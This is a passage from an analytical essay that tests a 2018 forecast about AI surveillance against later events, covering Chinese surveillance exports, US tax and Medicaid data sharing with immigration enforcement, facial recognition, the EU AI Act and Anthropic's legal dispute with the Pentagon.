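| Malaysia | Police cameras with facial recognition | The ruling coalition lost in May 2018 after six decades in power, and a longtime opposition leader became prime minister in 2022 |

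The results are mixed. Russia and Iran became harsher, but both were firmly authoritarian before 2018. In Sri Lanka, Zambia and Malaysia, which were closer to Wright's swing states, the opposition won power. Beraja and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Zambia and Uganda spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this, and Zambia's president lost power despite any such help.

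Nine countries are far too few to show what effect the purchases had. Wright chose them because of their reported ties to China, so there is no comparison group of similar countries that bought nothing. The purchases ranged from advice for censors to wearable cameras, and other events, such as Sri Lanka's debt crisis and Ethiopia's war, mattered more. Chinese equipment may have helped some of these governments without keeping them in power. The list does rule out the simplest version of the fear, that a country that buys Chinese surveillance can no longer vote out its rulers.

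### Chinese promotion and local demand

The Chinese state promotes this trade. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes how the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences trains researchers and spins off firms such as Geedge. Slides in the archive of the IETF, an internet standards body, cite Chinese media coverage of a speech by Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing. According to that coverage, Fang started the company to sell Great Firewall technology as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of investment abroad.

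Loans also help China sell surveillance technology. The African study, as quoted in Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), found that large Chinese loans were "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services." Beraja and colleagues, however, found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Both findings can be true, because a conditional loan may determine which company wins a contract without determining which governments want one.

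Demand better explains the timing of purchases, which rise when the buyer faces unrest at home. Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction does not rise at those times. Perth USAsia Centre's *Surveillance for sale* adds that Chinese firms offer complete systems at competitive prices to governments worried about crime or instability. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, argues that most governments want to choose among American, Chinese and other technologies rather than align with one side. Pakistan is a good example.

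Still, Chinese supply matters when other sellers leave. By the time the United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list in 2024 for facilitating human rights abuses, the Chinese company Geedge had already replaced it in Pakistan. A determined government would probably have looked for another supplier anyway, but China made one easy to find. Western export restrictions will achieve less as long as Chinese companies can replace the sellers that leave.

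Chinese equipment has spread widely, but the later evidence supports James Lewis's doubts, in Ahmed and colleagues, about the impact of the Chinese model. A government that buys Chinese cameras doesn't also get the neighborhood committees and self-censoring internet companies that China relies on at home, and few foreign governments have the party organization to build them.

### Influence over technical standards

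Wright also wrote that China was using its diplomatic and market power to shape global technical standards. His example was a new international committee on AI standards, where a Huawei director became chair and the United States won the secretariat, which helps guide the committee's decisions. China and the United States therefore already shared influence over the committee in 2018. The committee's best-known work so far, a 2023 standard on how organizations should manage AI, is voluntary.

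China's most ambitious attempt to spread its system was a 2019 proposal by Huawei and Chinese state bodies to redesign the internet's basic protocols. They presented the plan, called "New IP," at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Critics feared it would give governments more control over networks, and the agency never adopted it. Sales abroad may prove more effective because they do not need an international agency's approval, though only five foreign contracts are known. InterSecLab argues that Chinese companies are laying the foundation for a "federated" system of internet governance, in which client governments run their own national controls on Chinese infrastructure and the companies learn from each deployment.

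## Whether liberal democracies limited surveillance and resisted the rival model

No established democracy has copied China's system as a whole. But since 2025 the United States has given tax and health records to immigration officers, who can also identify people by scanning their faces. This has moved the country toward something Wright thought democracies would probably avoid. Judges have provided much of the resistance. The European Union, by contrast, has passed some of the limits Wright hoped for.

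### Why Wright was cautiously optimistic

Wright relied mainly on path dependence. He argued that countries with strong traditions of individual liberty would probably take the new technology in a different direction from countries without them. His example was Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program of the early 2000s that aimed to combine medical, financial and other data on people in the United States. The media and civil liberties groups objected and Congress cut off its funding, although some workarounds survived out of public view.

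He made a similar argument about technology giants, noting that American governments had broken up or restrained monopolies before, from Theodore Roosevelt's trust-busting to the limits on Microsoft in the 1990s. The comparison has held up only partly. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized online search but declined a year later to make it sell its Chrome browser. Another judge rejected the government's case for breaking up Meta.

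Wright also thought China's example might help democracies limit surveillance. Most people find data policy boring, but he expected them to care once they could see a real dystopia built on it. He expected democracies would then define themselves partly in opposition to China.

Wright did not expect any of this to happen by itself. The checks on the security services were "under attack today and need fortification," he wrote, though he thought fortifying them would be "more a repeat of past efforts than a fundamentally new challenge." He made a more precise prediction in Ahmed and colleagues, that democracies were "unlikely to allow the commonplace, unfettered integration" of their people's data. Because he specified "commonplace" and "unfettered," one unlawful transfer would not refute the prediction, but routine joining of records with few legal limits would.

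### "Democratic surveillance" in the pandemic

In April 2020 Wright argued that democracies needed more surveillance to control the coronavirus. His essay, *Coronavirus and the Future of Surveillance*, reprinted by Majalla, compared the West unfavorably with East Asia. South Korea had traced infections through credit card records and camera footage, and Taiwan had let hospitals and pharmacies see patients' travel histories. He wanted democracies to match the speed and scale of these responses without using the most intrusive methods.

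Wright proposed a large reserve of contact tracers, whom he called "John Snows" after the doctor who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854. They would work for public health bodies under democratic control, not for the police or the security services. He argued that governments should keep health data "ferociously ring-fenced and siloed" and not routinely add credit card, camera or mass immigration data to it.

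His 2020 position extends his 2018 one more than it revises it. He had already accepted surveillance for purposes such as counterterrorism, and he still objected to joined-up data. But his emphasis changed. In 2018 he told democracies to limit surveillance rigorously, and in 2020 he told them to be "unafraid" of strengthening it for public health. He argued from British history that a state can watch its people more and become more democratic at the same time. On this view, more surveillance is not in itself evidence against the resilience claim. It matters more who holds the data and what they may do with it.

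By that standard, democracies did well in the first year of the pandemic. In *Surveillance, Security, and Liberal Democracy in the Post-COVID World* (December 2020), Greitens found that many consolidated democracies had used surveillance without significantly compromising democratic standards. They had limited its scope and duration and kept it under democratic review. Some weaker democracies eroded, but mainly for reasons other than surveillance.

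### Tax and health records in the United States

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to open their files to each other. *Executive Order 14243* (2025) tells agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records" and to authorize the consolidation of those records. It also demands "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, including data stored by third parties. Its stated aim is to find waste and fraud, and it applies only as far as existing law allows. The watchdog group POGO argues in *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy* that the order serves deportation rather than efficiency.

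Congress restricted access to tax records after the Watergate scandal, but in 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people. Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* that ICE asked for the last known addresses of as many as 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each person first, but the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code, and gave ICE 47,289 records before a judge stopped it.

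On September 8, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the block on the IRS sharing taxpayer data with ICE. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure reviewed millions of records automatically "without any individual review." The court also warned that officials who willfully and illegally disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences," according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

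The ruling does not forbid all sharing. In an earlier case, the same court held that the law probably allows the IRS to give ICE an address after a complete and proper request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. Another appeals court, in Boston, is reviewing a February order that bars ICE from using the tax data. The government relies on an exception for criminal investigations, but judges suggested at an October 7 hearing that its reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

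The government has had more success with health records. A 2019 rule barred the use of health data for immigration enforcement, but ICE rescinded it and more than 20 states sued. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let Medicaid, the public insurance program for low-income people, give ICE the addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and immigration status of people living illegally in the states that sued. He blocked broader sharing, but thought Congress had clearly entitled the Department of Homeland Security to some data from other agencies, according to CBS News' *ICE can access some Medicaid information for deportation efforts after court ruling*.

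Officials broke those limits within weeks. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that in January officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. ICE shared the data with Palantir, a data analytics company whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. Palantir says the dataset has since been purged. In July the government admitted that it had mistakenly sent ICE the same file again, and ICE discovered that half a dozen users still had copies of the first one. An ICE official could not promise that searches had found every version.

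On September 3, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE may not see the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* in Becker's. But some sharing of health data for deportation remains legal, which directly breaches Wright's 2020 ring-fencing rule.

American data integration is becoming "commonplace," at least as an aim of government policy. It is not "unfettered," because courts have stopped parts of it and the main targets are noncitizens. Wright was right that American institutions would push back, but he was too optimistic about how well that would work, because courts can block future transfers much more easily than they can retrieve data already shared.

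### Facial recognition on American streets

Immigration officers also have an app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a photograph of their face. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and check those. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used the government's image databases while detaining protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

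A department document obtained by 404 Media states that people cannot refuse a scan by ICE's facial recognition app and that the government will keep the photographs for 15 years, even those that match nobody. This applies to citizens too. Agents had used the app about 100,000 times by early 2026, according to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. More than 1,000 state and local police agencies could eventually get a version of it. The timeline also cites a WIRED report that the app cannot reliably verify who someone is.

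The department says it has "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on the data, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. Illinois and Chicago dispute this in a lawsuit. They allege that in early 2025 the department withdrew a directive requiring it to test facial recognition for bias and let citizens opt out of some uses, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

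In 2019 Wright listed ways to tell digital regimes apart, including how far surveillance reaches beyond the secret services into ordinary policing and whether leaders use it for domestic political purposes. In the United States, surveillance has clearly spread further into ordinary policing. The scanning of protesters is a warning sign that leaders may be using it politically, but it does not show that agents chose people for their politics.

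### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Wright's essay treated technology companies mainly as a second threat to freedom, but in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, tried to limit what the government could do with its AI models. In January the Pentagon asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said these restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

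On February 27 the Secretary of War told the department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge found the measures to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), though the Pentagon remained free to stop buying from the company. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

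The government reasonably argues, on democratic grounds, that elected leaders and not a supplier should decide how the military uses its tools. But that leaves citizens relying on the law, and American law has large gaps. For example, agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The dispute shows that a company can face serious consequences for insisting on a limit that Wright expected democratic institutions to set, though it is not evidence that the Pentagon was using AI to watch Americans.

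### European law and British policing

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. Governments and companies may not use AI to rate people on their behavior or personal traits if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. The ban is a good example of democracies defining themselves against a rival, because European politicians often cited China when arguing for it. China never introduced the universal score those politicians feared.

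The Act also limits police use of live facial recognition in public places to a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A country must first pass its own law allowing this, and police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. When the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of the Act's other rules, it left these bans in force.

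The Act's limits do not cover national security, and they are looser for searches of recorded footage. Governments may also test them. In 2025, Hungary passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Tens of thousands of people still marched in Budapest.

Britain, outside the EU, has been more permissive. Police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police forces wrote tighter policies and then expanded its use. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. The government began consulting on a dedicated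 law in December 2025, and a month later said it would increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50.

British police delete the biometric data of people who don't match anyone on the list, whereas the American app stores such data for years. British practice is closer to Wright's prediction about joined-up data than to his advice to limit surveillance rigorously.

There is little evidence that the Chinese example led Washington to limit surveillance at home. The government treated Chinese access to Americans' health, financial and biometric data as a danger, and in April 2025 a Justice Department rule took effect that restricts bulk transfers of such data to China and five other countries. Less than three weeks earlier, Trump's order on information silos had made it easier for federal agencies to share this kind of data with each other.

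### Democratic decline and its causes

Wright wrote that falling support for democracy in Western polls was "a long way from a genuine weakening of Western democracy." That judgment has held up poorly for the United States. In its 2026 report, V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems using expert surveys, classed the country as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one, which it had not done in more than 50 years. Freedom House's 2026 report recorded a 20th consecutive year of global decline in freedom and lowered the American score, but still rated the country "Free."

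Neither organization attributes most of this to AI or China. V-Dem attributes the American decline mainly to the concentration of power in the presidency and weaker checks by Congress. Freedom House emphasizes coups, violence against protesters and attacks on constitutional safeguards. The timing also counts against AI as the main cause, because the run of declines that Freedom House reports began in 2006, six years before the advances that Wright thought made AI so useful for surveillance. Chinese equipment also had no obvious effect on elections in mature democracies, since those that imported it showed no erosion.

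The weakening of democracy matters a great deal to Wright's claim that democracies would be resilient, because he relied on checks and balances to contain surveillance. He worried that technology might undermine democracy. In the United States, the sequence looks closer to the reverse, because a stronger presidency has made it easier to combine data.

Wright's example of a fragile democracy was Brazil, where the share of people wanting a strong leader who would "break the rules" had risen from 48 percent to 89 percent in under two years. Brazil's courts have since convicted a former president, Jair Bolsonaro, of plotting a coup. Traditions of liberty and public opinion at the time were both imperfect predictors of which institutions would hold.

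### The appeal of the Chinese model

Opinion of China improved between 2024 and 2025 in many of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, but viewing China favorably is not the same as wanting its political system. In the 2025 survey, a median of 36 percent viewed China favorably and 54 percent unfavorably. Between 2019 and 2021, Afrobarometer asked people in 34 African countries which country offered the best model for development. About a third chose the United States and 22 percent chose China.

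Pew reported in 2024 that a median of 77 percent across 24 countries thought representative democracy was a good way to govern, while 26 percent said the same of a strong leader unchecked by courts or parliament. Many people were unhappy with how their own democracy worked, which could help an authoritarian politician at home without creating demand for Chinese-style rule.

### What the United States and China are competing over

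Some American policy has matched Wright's picture of a struggle between political systems. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, on a trade blacklist over their role in Xinjiang. President Joe Biden later described a contest between democracy and autocracy and held summits of democracies that excluded China.

Trump's second administration has mostly dropped that language. Its National Security Strategy of December 2025 promises good relations with other countries without imposing "democratic or other social change" on them. The biggest confrontation with China that year was over tariffs and rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It ended in a one-year trade truce that did not address how either country governs.

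Countries have not split neatly by type of regime over international agreements either. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on AI alongside France, Germany and India, while the United States and Britain refused. Russia first proposed the UN's new cybercrime treaty, which human rights groups feared would help governments pursue critics across borders. Britain, the EU, China and Russia signed it in October 2025, but the United States did not.

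The historian Lawrence Freedman anticipated some of this in a preface to a work by Ahmed and colleagues. He agreed that there was an ideological competition but noted that China, unlike the Soviet Union, depended on trade with the rest of the world. He also pointed to "rather old-fashioned geopolitical issues" in Asia and warned that America's alliances were already under pressure. Since 2018, military power, trade and technological leadership have explained more of China's and America's behavior than the difference between their political systems. That difference still makes each government more suspicious of the other, particularly over who controls data and communications networks.
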